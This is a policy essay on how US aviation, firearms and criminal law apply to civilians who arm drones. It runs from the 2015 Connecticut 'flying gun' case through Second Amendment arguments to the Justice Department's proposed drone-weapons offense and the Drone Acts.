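# Civilian Access to Weaponizable Drones and Autonomous Systems under Existing Law

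## What counts as a weaponizable drone, and the 2015 case that raised the legal question

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, is an aircraft with no person on board, flown by remote control or by software. US retailers sell drones to the general public, along with small ground robots that move on wheels, tracks or legs. Such a machine is weaponizable if it is lawful and harmless as sold but could carry a weapon, or become one, after modest changes. Many machines whose owners will never misuse them fit this definition, because a drone that can lift a small load can lift a harmful one. Arming a machine means attaching a weapon to it, as distinct from owning the machine or hurting someone with it.

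Aviation, firearms, criminal and trade law all apply to weaponizable drones, but legislators wrote much of that law for other purposes. In July 2015, after a teenager in Connecticut posted a video online, it became clear to a wide public how badly these laws fit together.

### The "flying gun"

Austin Haughwout was an 18-year-old mechanical engineering student when a 14-second video of his home-built drone appeared on YouTube on July 10, 2015. It shows the quadcopter (a drone with four rotors), about 18 inches long, hovering a few feet above the ground in woodland and firing a handgun four times. The shots injured no one. The video had almost two million views within two weeks. Haughwout's father told a local television station that his son had built the drone with a professor as a college project and had made sure he wasn't breaking any laws.

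Todd Lawrie, the police chief in Clinton, where the family lived, said in WTVR's *Police* (2015), "At this point, we can't find anything that's been violated." He added that the average person would expect some law against attaching a weapon to a drone. A sergeant in his department said in NBC Connecticut's *Father Says 'Flying Gun' Drone Video Broke No Laws* (2015) that no legislation prohibited what Haughwout had done if the gun went off somewhere a person could lawfully fire it.

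The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) came to much the same view. After reviewing the video with local police and other federal agencies, it told Newsweek, in a statement that Hackaday reproduced, that the device did not appear to violate any existing firearms regulations. This was an impression based on a short video, not a formal ruling.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, opened an investigation. Darrow (2015) explained in *This drone is packing heat, but it isn't breaking any laws* that two of the agency's general rules could apply. One forbids operating an aircraft so carelessly or recklessly that it endangers other people's lives or property. The other forbids a pilot to let any object drop from an aircraft if it creates a hazard, with an exception for pilots who take reasonable precautions. Neither rule mentions weapons.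 An aviation lawyer whom Darrow interviewed pointed out that people in remote parts of Texas legally hunt pigs from helicopters, so having a gun in the air is not an offense in itself. It is also unclear whether a fired bullet "drops" from an aircraft. Hackaday thought applying the rule this way would be undignified, like jailing Al Capone for tax evasion.

Jim Williams, who ran the FAA's drone office until mid-2015, said in 2013 that the rules on releasing things from aircraft would prohibit weapons on a civil aircraft, a remark Motherboard later reported. But in 2016, after leaving the agency, he told Motherboard that no federal law made it inherently illegal to put a gun on a drone, and that Haughwout had probably done nothing wrong.

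Opinion outside government was split. Peter Singer, a writer on defense technology, thought it obvious that the right to bear arms "applies to you as an individual" and gives nobody "a robotic right to bear arms", as Singer said in Connecticut Public's *Video of Unmanned "Drone" Firing a Handgun in Connecticut Raises Legal Questions* (2015). But Singer named no statute that Haughwout had broken, and said that the FAA was not equipped to police weapons. David McGuire of the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut told the same outlet that no specific state charge applied. Oregon and Wisconsin already banned weapons on drones, and Nevada had just passed a bill to do so. Connecticut's legislature had considered such a ban, for both police and civilians, in a larger bill on police surveillance, but the bill had failed.

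Tom Fuentes, a former FBI official, argued in the WTVR report that the flight might count as reckless conduct. He said the drone could have flown out of radio range and come down where a child could pick up the gun. This is a better argument than the one about dropped objects, because it rests on a danger that a gun in a holster does not pose. A reckless conduct charge would still have needed a prosecutor willing to show that this particular flight over the woods put somebody at risk.

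Police did arrest Haughwout that month. *Police arrest US teen who built gun-firing drone* (2015) reports that the charges, assault and interfering with an officer, arose from a physical altercation with police the previous Sunday and were unrelated to the drone.

### The fight over the subpoenas

In December 2015 a second video, about four minutes long, appeared on the same YouTube account. It showed a larger drone scorching a turkey carcass with a flamethrower. The FAA then issued subpoenas to Haughwout and his father, Bret, seeking sworn testimony from both and records of their drone flights, the flamethrower, any money the videos had earned and everyone present at the filming. The two refused, and the agency went to federal court to compel them to comply.

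Their lawyer, Mario Cerame, argued that the FAA had no authority to ask, because a small hobby drone was not an "aircraft". Federal law defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". Cerame said this was broad enough to include a baseball. The FAA tried to narrow the definition to things that are self-propelled and capable of causing injury, and Cerame replied that a bullet is both. He also told Motherboard, "The FAA is not supposed to regulate guns," and said local police and state law could deal with those.

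On July 18, 2016, Judge Jeffrey Meyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled for the FAA in *Huerta v. Haughwout et al*. To have a court enforce a subpoena, an agency need only show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the request is relevant to that purpose, that it does not already hold the information, and that it followed its own procedure. It need not first prove that the target falls under its authority, since an investigation is partly meant to find that out. Meyer called the statutory definition of aircraft "stunningly broad" and found it plausible that the drones fell within it. He gave the family 30 days to comply but left them free to invoke the right against self-incrimination.

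The judge then added several pages that matter more for the general question than the order does. Meyer wrote that if the FAA had been seeking a penalty for flying on the family's own land, the Haughwouts would have raised "substantial questions" about its power. The agency seemed to him to claim authority over all the outdoor air in the country, but the statute uses the term "navigable airspace", and he reasoned that Congress surely knows that states and towns usually regulate what people do in their backyards. He also cited *United States v. Causby*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision under which landowners' property extends upward at least as far as they can use the air above their land. Meyer did not decide whether that principle still applies once someone flies an object at home, since the case did not require it.

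The FAA won the right to question the Haughwouts through subpoenas, which aviation lawyers writing for Mondaq described as first steps toward possible civil penalties. *Federal Judge Suggests Limits to FAA Authority to Regulate Airspace*, a commentary from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, said that after such an opinion the agency might not want to seek penalties against the Haughwouts in that court. The clerk closed the case without any finding that either Haughwout had broken a rule.

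Bills in Connecticut would have made arming a drone a class C felony, Digital Trends reported. In 2018, Congress passed Section 363, which forbids operating a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon without federal authorization. State Aviation Journal's *FAA Reminds Us; Drones and Weapons, a Dangerous Mix* (2019) reported that the FAA was reminding the public of the ban in August 2019. Repeating the 2015 flight without that authorization would therefore now violate federal law.

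### Armed machines, ordinary machines and misused ones

Officials' statements about the 2015 case all concerned a drone with a weapon attached. That is the most alarming case and the easiest to write a law about, because the weapon is visible and a hobbyist has few innocent reasons to attach one.

If the owner removes the handgun from the drone and locks it in a cabinet at home, the house contains a hobby aircraft and a lawfully owned firearm, as many American homes must. A rule against keeping both in one home would almost entirely affect people who intend no harm. But someone who does intend harm may keep the two separate until shortly before acting, and until then a prosecutor would need evidence of a plan, because having both items doesn't prove intent.

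A drone can also do damage without a weapon or any modification. In the same month as the flying gun, several drones appeared over the North Fire, a wildfire beside a Los Angeles-area freeway. Fire crews held back their water-dropping helicopters for up to 20 minutes for fear of a midair collision, according to WTVR. The operators were presumably hobbyists filming the fire, but a hostile pilot could try to cause a collision on purpose. A drone's camera could also be used to watch a building before a burglary or an attack. A ban on arming drones doesn't cover any of these uses, and the law that applied over the fire was a temporary flight restriction, with civil fines of $1,000 to $25,000.

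People arguing about civilian drones often switch from one of these situations to another. Someone who says armed drones should be illegal may not disagree with someone who says nobody should need a license for a camera drone.

### The machines, their prices and their numbers

The most familiar drone is the camera quadcopter. It comes ready to fly, hovers when the pilot lets go of the sticks, and usually needs only a handheld controller and a phone as its screen. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and fast, and its pilot steers by live video from its onboard camera. Many hobbyists assemble theirs from parts. A fixed-wing model looks and flies like a small airplane. It generally flies farther than a quadcopter on the same battery but cannot hover. The FAA's flight rules do not apply to ground robots. Free autopilot software, which keeps a vehicle stable and steers it along a route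 without constant human control, exists for all of these types.

Drone and model aircraft hobbyists also differ in how much they own and fly. In a 2025 FAA survey, recreational flyers who described themselves as drone operators but not model aircraft operators owned an average of 1.8 aircraft and made 26 flights a year. Those who flew model aircraft but not drones owned 13.5 and made 143 flights, typically with heavier, fixed-wing aircraft. A law aimed at newcomers with a single quadcopter would most affect people in the older model aircraft hobby.

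Official price data exist only for imports, and customs officers sort drones by weight, so no public figure separates an FPV drone from a camera drone. Ground robots fall outside the category. The data still give a fair idea of what a flying drone costs. In 2025, the average declared value of a drone under 250 grams (0.55 pounds) from China or Hong Kong was roughly $400. In the next class, up to 55 pounds, the average was $1,446 for aircraft from China, $784 for those from Taiwan and $372 for those from Hong Kong. Shop prices will be higher because importers and retailers add their costs. Professional models sell for roughly $5,000 to $50,000. The overall average for the 250-gram to 55-pound class is less useful because the FAA gives it as $4,500 in its text, but its country table works out to about half that, and a few hundred expensive aircraft from Canada raise both figures.

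How many drones are there? The most recent official count, which the FAA published in mid-2026, is for the end of 2025:

| Group | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered for commercial and other nonrecreational use | 424,516 | Aircraft |
| Registered for recreation | 323,079 | People |
| Recreational fleet, FAA estimate | about 1.55 million | Aircraft |
| Under 0.55 pounds, FAA estimate | 885,000 | Aircraft, mostly exempt from registration |

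FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gave a total of 837,513 "drones registered" as of November 2025, combining 371,334 recreational flyers, 453,635 commercial aircraft and 12,544 paper registrations. Because a single recreational registration covers everything its holder flies, the total is not a count of drones.

The estimate of the recreational fleet is also uncertain. The FAA gives a range of 0.41 million to 1.93 million aircraft. The agency says it calculated its central figure by multiplying the number of registrants by the average number of aircraft each one flies, but its published averages, 2.8 for most registrants and 5.0 for those with larger fleets, yield only about 0.96 million. Americans clearly own many more drones than the government has individually on record. Even if every drone were registered individually, the FAA would know who is responsible for each aircraft but not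 what it carries.

### Four points at which law can act

Between an ordinary purchase and an injury there are four moments at which a legislature can step in.

*Acquiring* covers purchase, download and construction. Rules at this stage might require a license, a background check or a record of the sale. They apply earliest and to every buyer, but they don't easily distinguish one use from another. Bill Piedra, a Connecticut drone builder who spoke to Connecticut Public, had made a drone that carries a life preserver to a swimmer in distress. A rule based on what a drone can lift would cover both his drone and Haughwout's.

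*Arming* is the moment someone attaches the weapon. The failed Connecticut bills targeted this step. A law against arming can cover a drone that is never flown, and it leaves ordinary owners alone, but police will seldom learn of the act unless the builder films it. The FAA certifies crewed aircraft and requires a new inspection for a major modification such as mounting a gun. It has no such process for hobbyists' drones, and Motherboard wrote in 2016 that one would end the home-building hobby.

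*Operating* covers where and how a machine is flown or driven, and what it carries. Both FAA rules that came up in 2015 regulate operation, and so does Section 363. The flight restriction over the North Fire did too, and it shows the main advantage of regulating operation, which is that a rule can cover an unarmed machine in a dangerous place.

*Harming* means causing injury or damage, or making a threat. The ordinary criminal law of assault, murder and property damage applies whatever the tool, and it places no burden on people who have done nothing wrong. Its weakness is that it applies only after the harm, so it did not reach the Haughwout case, in which nobody was hurt.

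The bodies of law that bear on these four points each have their own purpose. Aviation law is meant to keep aircraft safe, use airspace efficiently, and protect people and property on the ground. Firearms law is meant to control which weapons people may make, sell and own, and to keep guns from people legislators consider dangerous. Export law is meant to keep goods and knowledge with military uses away from foreign governments and groups that might use them against the exporting country or its allies. A handgun on a ground robot in a Connecticut backyard would involve only firearms law and the state's criminal law, because the robot never leaves the ground or crosses a border.

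## The case for open access and punishing misuse

Many people want the law to punish the misuse of drones rather than restrict buying, downloading or building. Civil-liberties groups, drone builders and pilots, and gun-rights writers all hold some version of this view, for different reasons. Only the gun-rights writers defend a right to put a weapon on a drone. The others mostly defend camera drones and the freedom to tinker with them.

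### Civil liberties and the right to film

Stanley (2026), in *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that US policy is turning drones into a tool that police, government and big companies can use but ordinary people barely can. He writes that flights intended to hurt someone or damage property are "extremely rare", and that when a drone turns up where it shouldn't, the operator is almost always "clueless and careless". Police and security officials have told him that they can resolve virtually every illegal flight by finding the pilot and giving them a talking-to.

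Stanley also thinks officials conflate the danger that a drone will injure somebody with the danger that it will photograph them. The ACLU sees the ability to photograph as a reason to protect drone flights. An amateur photographer's drone in Texas revealed pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse into a waterway, and criminal charges followed. Laura Donohue, a Georgetown law professor, made the constitutional argument at a May 2025 hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Against Drones* (2026). She said that courts have long treated video recording as protected speech, and that the right to record government employees in public helps citizens hold them to account. A restriction must not burden much more speech than the government's legitimate purpose requires.

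The ACLU's main example of a security claim used to restrict filming is an FAA flight restriction around immigration enforcement vehicles. It barred drones within half a mile of any Immigration and Customs Enforcement or Customs and Border Protection vehicle, according to *The FAA's "Temporary" Flight Restriction for Drones*, a statement from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. These vehicles move, so a pilot filming a street could break the rule without knowing it. In January 2026, the New York Times, the Washington Post and other media organizations joined EFF in demanding that the FAA lift the restriction, which was to last 21 months. The FAA updated its notice that year, according to Embry-Riddle's online aviation textbook *United States*.

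Stanley's claim that malicious flights are rare relies largely on what officials have told him, and he gives no count. The federal inquiry into the mass drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 supports him. Jennifer Daskal, who was a White House homeland security adviser at the time, told the senators that investigators found no malicious activity and that many of the "drones" were airplanes and helicopters. But the head of Florida's prisons told the same hearing about drones that deliver drugs and phones to inmates. Those pilots act deliberately, and a warning won't stop them. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, found that the number of violent plots involving drones had risen sharply over five years. Malicious flights can still be a tiny share of all flights, so Stanley's claim can still be true of the typical stray drone, but it is a weaker guide to the worst case,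 which is what security agencies plan for.

The ACLU also worries about price. In December 2025 the Trump administration imposed what Stanley calls a sweeping ban on foreign-made drones. The Chinese manufacturer DJI had reportedly held about 80 percent of the US market. Before the ban, an American counterpart to an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse. Skydio, an American maker, tried to sell to consumers but retreated to the police market. Stanley fears that drones will become specialty equipment for police and the military.

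The ACLU would accept powers to ban or bring down drones if Congress defined those powers narrowly, built in checks against abuse and gave drone operators a fair chance to contest any action against them. Donohue proposed requiring officers to get a warrant before targeting a particular drone, except in emergencies and at the border. Stanley would even let towns ban drone flights within their limits, including deliveries by companies such as Amazon, so long as the rules did not single out newsgathering. He also wants people on the ground to be able to find out who is operating any government or corporate drone overhead.

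His report never discusses civilians who arm drones. When civil-liberties groups discuss weapons, they worry about police having them and complain that there is too little law. EFF objects that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on any statute. It also points to a company that planned to test weaponized drones as a safety measure in schools in Georgia and Florida in the fall of 2026.

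### Builders, pilots and open tools

Hobbyists did much to create the consumer drone. The podcast episode *When your invention becomes a weapon*, from Should This Exist?, credits part of the drone's spread to Chris Anderson, who launched an open-source community whose members share drone designs and code. Open tools let a student or a small company change one part of working autopilot software instead of writing all of it. A rule restricting that software would affect all of these users in order to reach the few who misuse it.

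Shooting News Weekly, a gun-rights site, made the fullest version of this complaint during the New Jersey scare, when the FAA closed some airspace to drones and members of Congress proposed new powers to bring them down. It argued that a general ban would end real estate photography, power line inspections, engineering surveys and searches for missing people, including flights by licensed pilots who had passed a background check. On this view, criminals, spies and foreign adversaries would fly anyway, so a ban would ground only people who posed no threat.

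The argument that criminals will ignore access restrictions is weaker than its supporters suggest, because people also break the laws against murder. A restriction's value depends on whether it makes harm more difficult to commit or gives police a reason to step in early. A license requirement for buying a drone might stop an impulsive buyer, because a shop would turn them away. The argument is much stronger for software that is already on thousands of computers, since a person planning a crime could get a copy without dealing with anyone who has a duty to refuse.

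Opponents also say that new bills repeat existing bans. Shooting News Weekly said that civilians may not mount guns on drones or drop objects from them. Section 363 broadly supports the claim about guns, but the claim about dropped objects overstates the FAA's rule on hazardous drops. Section 363 also applies only to aircraft, and its penalty is a civil fine of up to $25,000. *Gunba Control* (Szymanski, 2021) found no comparable law for armed ground robots. A bill that made it a crime to fly an armed drone would therefore add a heavier penalty to an existing ban, while a bill on armed ground robots would fill a gap.

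Like hobbyists, commercial operators dislike bans, but the two groups' interests differ on other issues. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would let certain operators fly drones beyond their line of sight, with private companies managing the traffic. Stanley points out that those companies might decide whether a news crew or a delivery drone gets a piece of airspace. The industry has also opposed the local bans that the ACLU wants to allow.

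### The Second Amendment argument

Gun-rights writers make a practical argument as well as a constitutional one. The Open Source Defense newsletter *Drone terrorism is here, it’s just the government doing it* argues that drones add little to what a violent person can already do. High explosives have let people commit mass violence and survive it since the nineteenth century. The newsletter contends that such attacks are rare because "vanishingly few people" want to commit them, and that laws have only a marginal effect. It cites the wave of ISIS-inspired attacks in the Americas, Europe and Australia between 2014 and 2019. The attacks rose and fell roughly six to twelve months after the group's territory did, although trucks, guns and bomb ingredients were no harder to get at the end than at the beginning.

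This is decent evidence that motive matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect from new tools, because the tools stayed the same throughout the period. According to the newsletter, drones do change the position of governments by letting them watch or strike one person without alarming everyone else. It therefore warns, as the ACLU does, against a world in which only the state has good drones.

The constitutional argument rests mainly on three Supreme Court decisions. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court struck down a ban on handguns in the home and held that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep and bear arms, whether or not they serve in a militia. The right extends in principle to "all instruments that constitute bearable arms", including those invented since the founding. But the Court limited it to weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes such as self-defense,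 and accepted a historical tradition of prohibiting people from carrying "dangerous and unusual weapons".

*Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016) concerned a woman convicted of possessing a stun gun. The state's highest court had upheld the ban, partly because stun guns were a modern invention and were not in common use when the Second Amendment was adopted. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning as inconsistent with *Heller* and sent the case back without deciding whether the ban was valid. In a separate opinion joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a state may ban a weapon only if it is both dangerous and unusual. After *Caetano*, a government cannot defend a ban on armed drones merely by pointing out that drones are new.

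*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) set the current test for Second Amendment challenges. If the Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the Constitution presumptively protects it, and the government must show that its restriction fits the nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Most federal appeals courts had also weighed the burden on gun owners against public safety, but *Bruen* forbids that.

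To use these cases, someone who wants to arm a drone must first show that it is an "arm" a person can "bear". Terzian's *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013) argues that nothing in *Heller* confines the right to weapons carried in the hands, and concludes that robotic weapons were not yet protected arms but could become so. On the next question, history, Shooting News Weekly contends that bans on arming drones have no historical backing, and that a country whose eighteenth-century citizens could own warships should not be shocked by a privately owned incendiary drone. Bearing Arms' *Future Weapons Are Already Protected by Second Amendment* (2025) expects criminals to misuse robots and argues that the Amendment should cover the weapons people would need against them.

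Szymanski, an Army lawyer who taught at West Point, considered three hypothetical machines, each with a handgun that fires only on its owner's command over a live video link. He expected courts to uphold a ban on a flying drone that guards the outside of a house, because stray bullets are more dangerous outdoors and a passerby could pick up a grounded drone with a gun inside. He expected the same for a walking robot that accompanies its owner in public, since nobody nearby could tell whether it was about to shoot. But he thought courts would probably strike down a ban on a robot that works only indoors, because self-defense at home is the core of the right in *Heller* and some people, such as an elderly man with arthritis, might be unable to handle a pistol safely. Part of this analysis used the balancing that *Bruen* later ended, but the points about common use and danger still apply.

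The common-use requirement is the biggest obstacle, because hardly anyone owns an armed drone. A manufacturer could argue that the relevant weapon is the ordinary handgun inside the drone, and the government would reply that a handgun on a flying robot is a new kind of weapon. Szymanski called the outcome a toss-up. *From Muskets to Machine Guns?* (White 2026) criticizes the requirement as circular, because a government can ban a weapon early and then cite its rarity as the reason the Constitution doesn't protect it. Section 363 has kept armed drones rare in this way, since few people will buy a machine they aren't allowed to fly.

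White's reading of the history also weakens the comparison with warships. He reads the Amendment very broadly, as giving citizens a right to machine guns. Yet he points out that armed merchant ships could legally fight in the War of 1812 only because President Madison licensed them. He concludes that even if the Amendment protects owning warcraft, at sea or in the air, the government may still regulate their use. Section 363 regulates use, so it could survive even under White's theory.

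Some people with good reason to make the Second Amendment argument have declined to. According to Blannelberry's *Can Private Citizens Arm Personal Drones?*, Mario Cerame, who represented the Connecticut teenager behind the 2015 "flying gun", said that raising it in his brief would be "too cute". Cerame was not sure the Amendment covered gun drones at all, and he thought it would be hard to call this one a self-defense tool because its aim was so poor. Dave Workman of the Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms called the idea of arming a drone interesting, but said he had never heard of anyone wanting to do it. He asked what would happen if the drone crashed with a loaded gun on it.

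No court appears to have ruled on whether the Second Amendment protects an armed drone. The Connecticut litigation ended with an order about subpoenas. The closest pending case is the Supreme Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), now called *Khaya v. Cook County*, which concerns whether the Constitution protects a right to possess AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles. Joseph Blocher, a Duke law professor, described it as the Court's "first real engagement" with which arms the Amendment protects (Gooding, 2026, *Supreme Court to decide whether AR-15 bans violate Second Amendment*). CBS News reported in *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) that the justices seemed closely divided when they heard the case on December 2, 2026. If the Court makes protection depend on how many people own a weapon, it will almost certainly not cover armed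 drones. If the Court treats popularity as irrelevant, a government defending a drone ban would have to find historical support for it.

### What each group concedes

Stanley accepts that the security threats are real, that drones flown by ordinary people can invade privacy and endanger others, and that bans make sense in many places. Donohue thinks the current counter-drone powers violate the Constitution, but told the senators that the government needs authority to meet these threats.

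Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, said that the drone industry had been asking for several years for clear rules, and for state and local police to have counter-drone powers that they would use responsibly. Manufacturers and delivery companies have a commercial reason to want both, because one serious attack could turn the public against all drones.

Open Source Defense admits that some acts of violence are possible only with a drone. It maintains that "Drones are Second Amendment arms", but adds that this gives nobody a right to fly explosives into a neighbor's car. Shooting News Weekly's *Is it Time to Consider Drones as Must-Have Personal Defense Gear?* reproduced the passage containing the quoted claim. White would let the government regulate explosives and disarm people who have proved dangerous. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pressed Peter Patterson, the lawyer challenging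 the AR-15 bans, on what legislatures could still do about mass shootings. According to Gooding (2026), in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*, he named restrictions on carrying weapons and on violent felons, "red flag" laws with due process, and special protection for schools. If the same measures applied to drones, a legislature could forbid armed flights over a school and keep armed drones away from violent felons, even if the Second Amendment protected owning them.

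## The case for new crimes and controls

Two groups of reformers want laws that apply before anyone gets hurt. Federal prosecutors and several US senators want to make arming a drone a serious crime, which would not affect ordinary owners. Security researchers want governments to control the product itself, which would affect everyone who buys a drone and many people who build one.

### The Justice Department's draft offense

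In 2022 the US Department of Justice sent Congress a draft bill called the Crime-Free and Secure Skies Act. It would have added a section 40B, "Misuse of unmanned aircraft", to title 18, the main federal criminal code. The part on weapons applies to anyone who knowingly:

- equips or arms a drone with a weapon
- possesses, receives, transfers, operates or produces an armed drone
- discharges or deploys a weapon using a drone
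- uses a drone to cause serious bodily injury, or property damage of more than $1,000

The weapons include firearms, explosives, weapons of mass destruction and any "dangerous weapon", which US law defines as an item used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. Devices that can jam or damage electronics also count if the Attorney General has classified them as restricted. The last offense on the list requires no weapon. The Department wanted it to cover people who crash a drone into an airplane, a building or a person.

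"Knowingly" is a fairly low standard. A prosecutor would have to show that the defendant knew the drone was carrying a weapon, but not that the defendant intended to hurt anyone. Austin Haughwout, the Connecticut teenager who filmed his gun-firing drone in 2015, would have committed this offense before the drone left the ground, and could have faced ten years in prison. The judge's later doubts about the FAA's power over a family's backyard would hardly have helped him. Federal jurisdiction would exist if the drone or the gun had ever crossed a state line, or if the drone used radio frequencies that federal agencies regulate.

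The rest of section 40B covers drones that carry contraband, disrupt aircraft or emergency work, hide their identity or enter forbidden airspace. The maximum prison terms start at five or ten years, depending on the offense. Any resulting injury or property damage raises the maximum to 20 years, and if someone dies, the defendant can face life imprisonment or execution. Threats, attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties as the completed offense.

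The 20-year maximum is very harsh because it applies no matter how small the damage is. A pilot who knowingly switched off Remote ID, the signal that gives a drone's identity and location in flight, and then broke somebody's window could in theory face 20 years. A judge would be unlikely to impose that sentence, but prosecutors can use a high maximum as leverage in plea negotiations.

The draft has two exceptions. One exempts anything that a federal, state, tribal or local government does, authorizes or contracts for, which would cover police forces and weapons manufacturers with government contracts. The other allows a drone to damage property if the owner consents; the Department had in mind competitions in which "battle drones" attack each other. The draft has no exception for self-defense, or for arming a drone on one's own land and firing it where nobody could be hit.

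The airspace offense has a stricter mental element, requiring that the defendant knew the flight was unlawful, though not which law it broke. The Department suggested that prosecutors could prove this with warning signs, an earlier warning from officials, or evidence that the pilot had disabled geofencing, the built-in software limits that keep a drone out of mapped areas. The knowledge requirement protects the careless hobbyist whom the ACLU's Jay Stanley describes, but it gives much less protection to a journalist who knows about a flight restriction, considers it unconstitutional and flies anyway. Under a rule like the FAA's half-mile restriction around immigration enforcement vehicles, such a journalist would risk a five-year felony.

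### A fatal attack and a $25,000 fine

The Department's best-known argument is that a fatal attack with an armed drone would violate Section 363, which carries a maximum sanction of a $25,000 civil fine. This is correct about Section 363 but misleading about what would happen to the attacker, who would also have committed murder under the law of any state.

Hardee and Torphy (2025), a Justice Department lawyer and an FBI unit chief, repeated the argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025. In their own testimony, they cited a defendant who received a life sentence for a murder conspiracy that involved plans for armed drones. They also argued, more carefully, that prosecutors' ability to get a proportionate sentence is "hit or miss" because it depends on whether the conduct falls under a federal offense that Congress wrote for some other purpose.

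That point is strongest before anyone has been hurt. Suppose police find a drone in a garage with a handgun mounted on it. The owner bought the handgun lawfully, has threatened nobody and has left no evidence of a plan. Section 363 doesn't apply until the drone flies, and even then it provides only for a fine. Under section 40B the police could arrest the owner immediately. The prospect of ten years for arming a drone is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit murder, but the police might have that person in custody before the attack.

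The draft also contains procedural changes that could matter more for prevention than the prison terms. It would let investigators seek wiretaps for any section 40B offense and add the weapons offense to a federal list of terrorism-related crimes. People who knowingly help someone commit a crime on that list can be guilty of giving material support to terrorists, so a person who supplied a drone for an attack would be easier to charge. Prosecutors would have more time to bring a case, and courts would start by presuming that the defendant should stay in jail until trial.

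These changes make sense for a terrorist cell. But the weapons offense requires no intent to harm, so the presumption of jail would also apply to a teenager who put a gun on a drone for a YouTube video. A legislature could avoid this by creating a lesser offense for arming a drone and reserving the terrorism consequences for people who meant to hurt or frighten someone, but the Department's draft doesn't make that distinction.

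At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, argued for acting early. "We can't wait until a creative criminal or terrorist succeeds," he said in *Prepared Opening Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*. He was arguing for wider counter-drone powers (legal authority to detect, track, take over or bring down a drone), but his reasoning applies at least as well to a law making it a crime to arm a drone. Under any such law, though, police would seldom learn of the arming in time.

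### From the Drone Act to the 2027 defense bill

Senator Grassley took up the idea in Congress with the Drone Act of 2022. His office's *Summary of the Drone Act of 2022* described trafficking organizations that use drones to bomb their rivals, and called for federal law to stop "such an arms race before it has a chance to start". But most of its evidence from the United States was about smuggling and scouting. Border agents commonly identified up to 500 drone crossings a day along one quarter-mile stretch of the Rio Grande Valley. Federal prison staff identified 116 drones around their facilities in the second half of 2021 and recovered 16 of them with substantial contraband. These figures support the offenses of smuggling and hiding a drone's identity better than the offense of arming one.

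The next version, the U.S. Senate's *Drone Act of 2023*, had one other Republican and four Democrats as cosponsors. It kept the Department's weapons offense almost word for word but softened several other parts of the draft. The table gives the maximum prison terms.

| Conduct | Department's 2022 draft | Drone Act of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming a drone, or possessing or firing an armed one | 10 years | 10 years |
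| Using a drone to cause serious injury or property damage | 20 years, for damage above $1,000 | 20 years, for damage above $5,000 or any damage to critical infrastructure |
| Disrupting police, emergency or military work | 10 years | 2 years |
| Hiding a drone's identity or lights | 5 years | 5 years |
| Knowingly flying where federal law forbids it | 5 years | 5 years |
| Carrying contraband | 10 years | 10 years |
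| Any of these, if minor injury or damage results | 20 years | No general increase |
| Any of these, if someone dies | Life, or the death penalty | The same, except for disrupting official work |

The 2023 bill also required proof that a person hid a drone's identity or lights "willfully" as well as knowingly. It added exceptions for avalanche control and for other licensed uses of weapons to reduce danger in hazardous environments. Under the Department's draft, a private contractor who used a drone to set off small avalanches above a ski slope would have needed some form of government authorization to avoid committing a felony.

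Neither bill applies to ground robots. A person could mount a handgun on a wheeled machine and drive it around a yard without committing the new weapons offense, although other laws might apply. Reformers argue for a drone offense on the grounds that a remotely operated weapon is dangerous and police should be able to step in early. That argument would also justify covering ground robots. The drafters were mainly worried about aircraft, borders and prisons, which probably explains the omission.

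The 2023 bill went to the Judiciary Committee and expired with that Congress in January 2025. In their July testimony, Hardee and Torphy praised legislation that Grassley had introduced with the Department's help and said it had bipartisan support in both chambers. Congress increased some drone penalties later that year. It is unclear whether any bill pending in December 2026 contains the full section 40B offense.

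Several pending bills could easily be mistaken for Grassley's, but none is aimed at people who arm drones. Representative Lou Correa's DRONE Act of 2025 has nearly the same name, but wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *DRONE Act of 2025*, lists its subjects as aviation and the administration and funding of law enforcement. The U.S. Senate's *Drone Espionage Act* (2026), which Grassley reported from committee in February, concerns people who use drones to film defense information. CBS News reported that Senator Tom Cotton's Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act would let trained private operators of places such as hospitals and power plants stop threatening drones themselves.

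The most important bill to watch is the annual defense authorization, because Congress often attaches unrelated measures to it. The fiscal 2026 version included the SAFER SKIES Act, which gave state and local police counter-drone powers. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a fiscal 2027 version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The bill was still pending in early December.

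A law firm's summary of the drone provisions, by Wakefield, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Drones and National Security*, describes a possible new military command for robotic systems, joint work with Ukraine and Israel, and limits on the foreign parts the military may buy. It does not mention a crime of arming a drone, but it is selective and dates from July 1, before the House debated amendments to the bill. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists amendments on subjects as varied as the Afghanistan War Commission's final report and foreign students at the US Military Academy. An amendment could also add a drone offense.

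### Controls on what people can buy and print

An arming offense applies only once someone attaches a weapon to a drone or causes harm with it. Reformers who want the law to intervene earlier have to regulate the drone itself. Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised the possibility of controls at the point of sale in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI.

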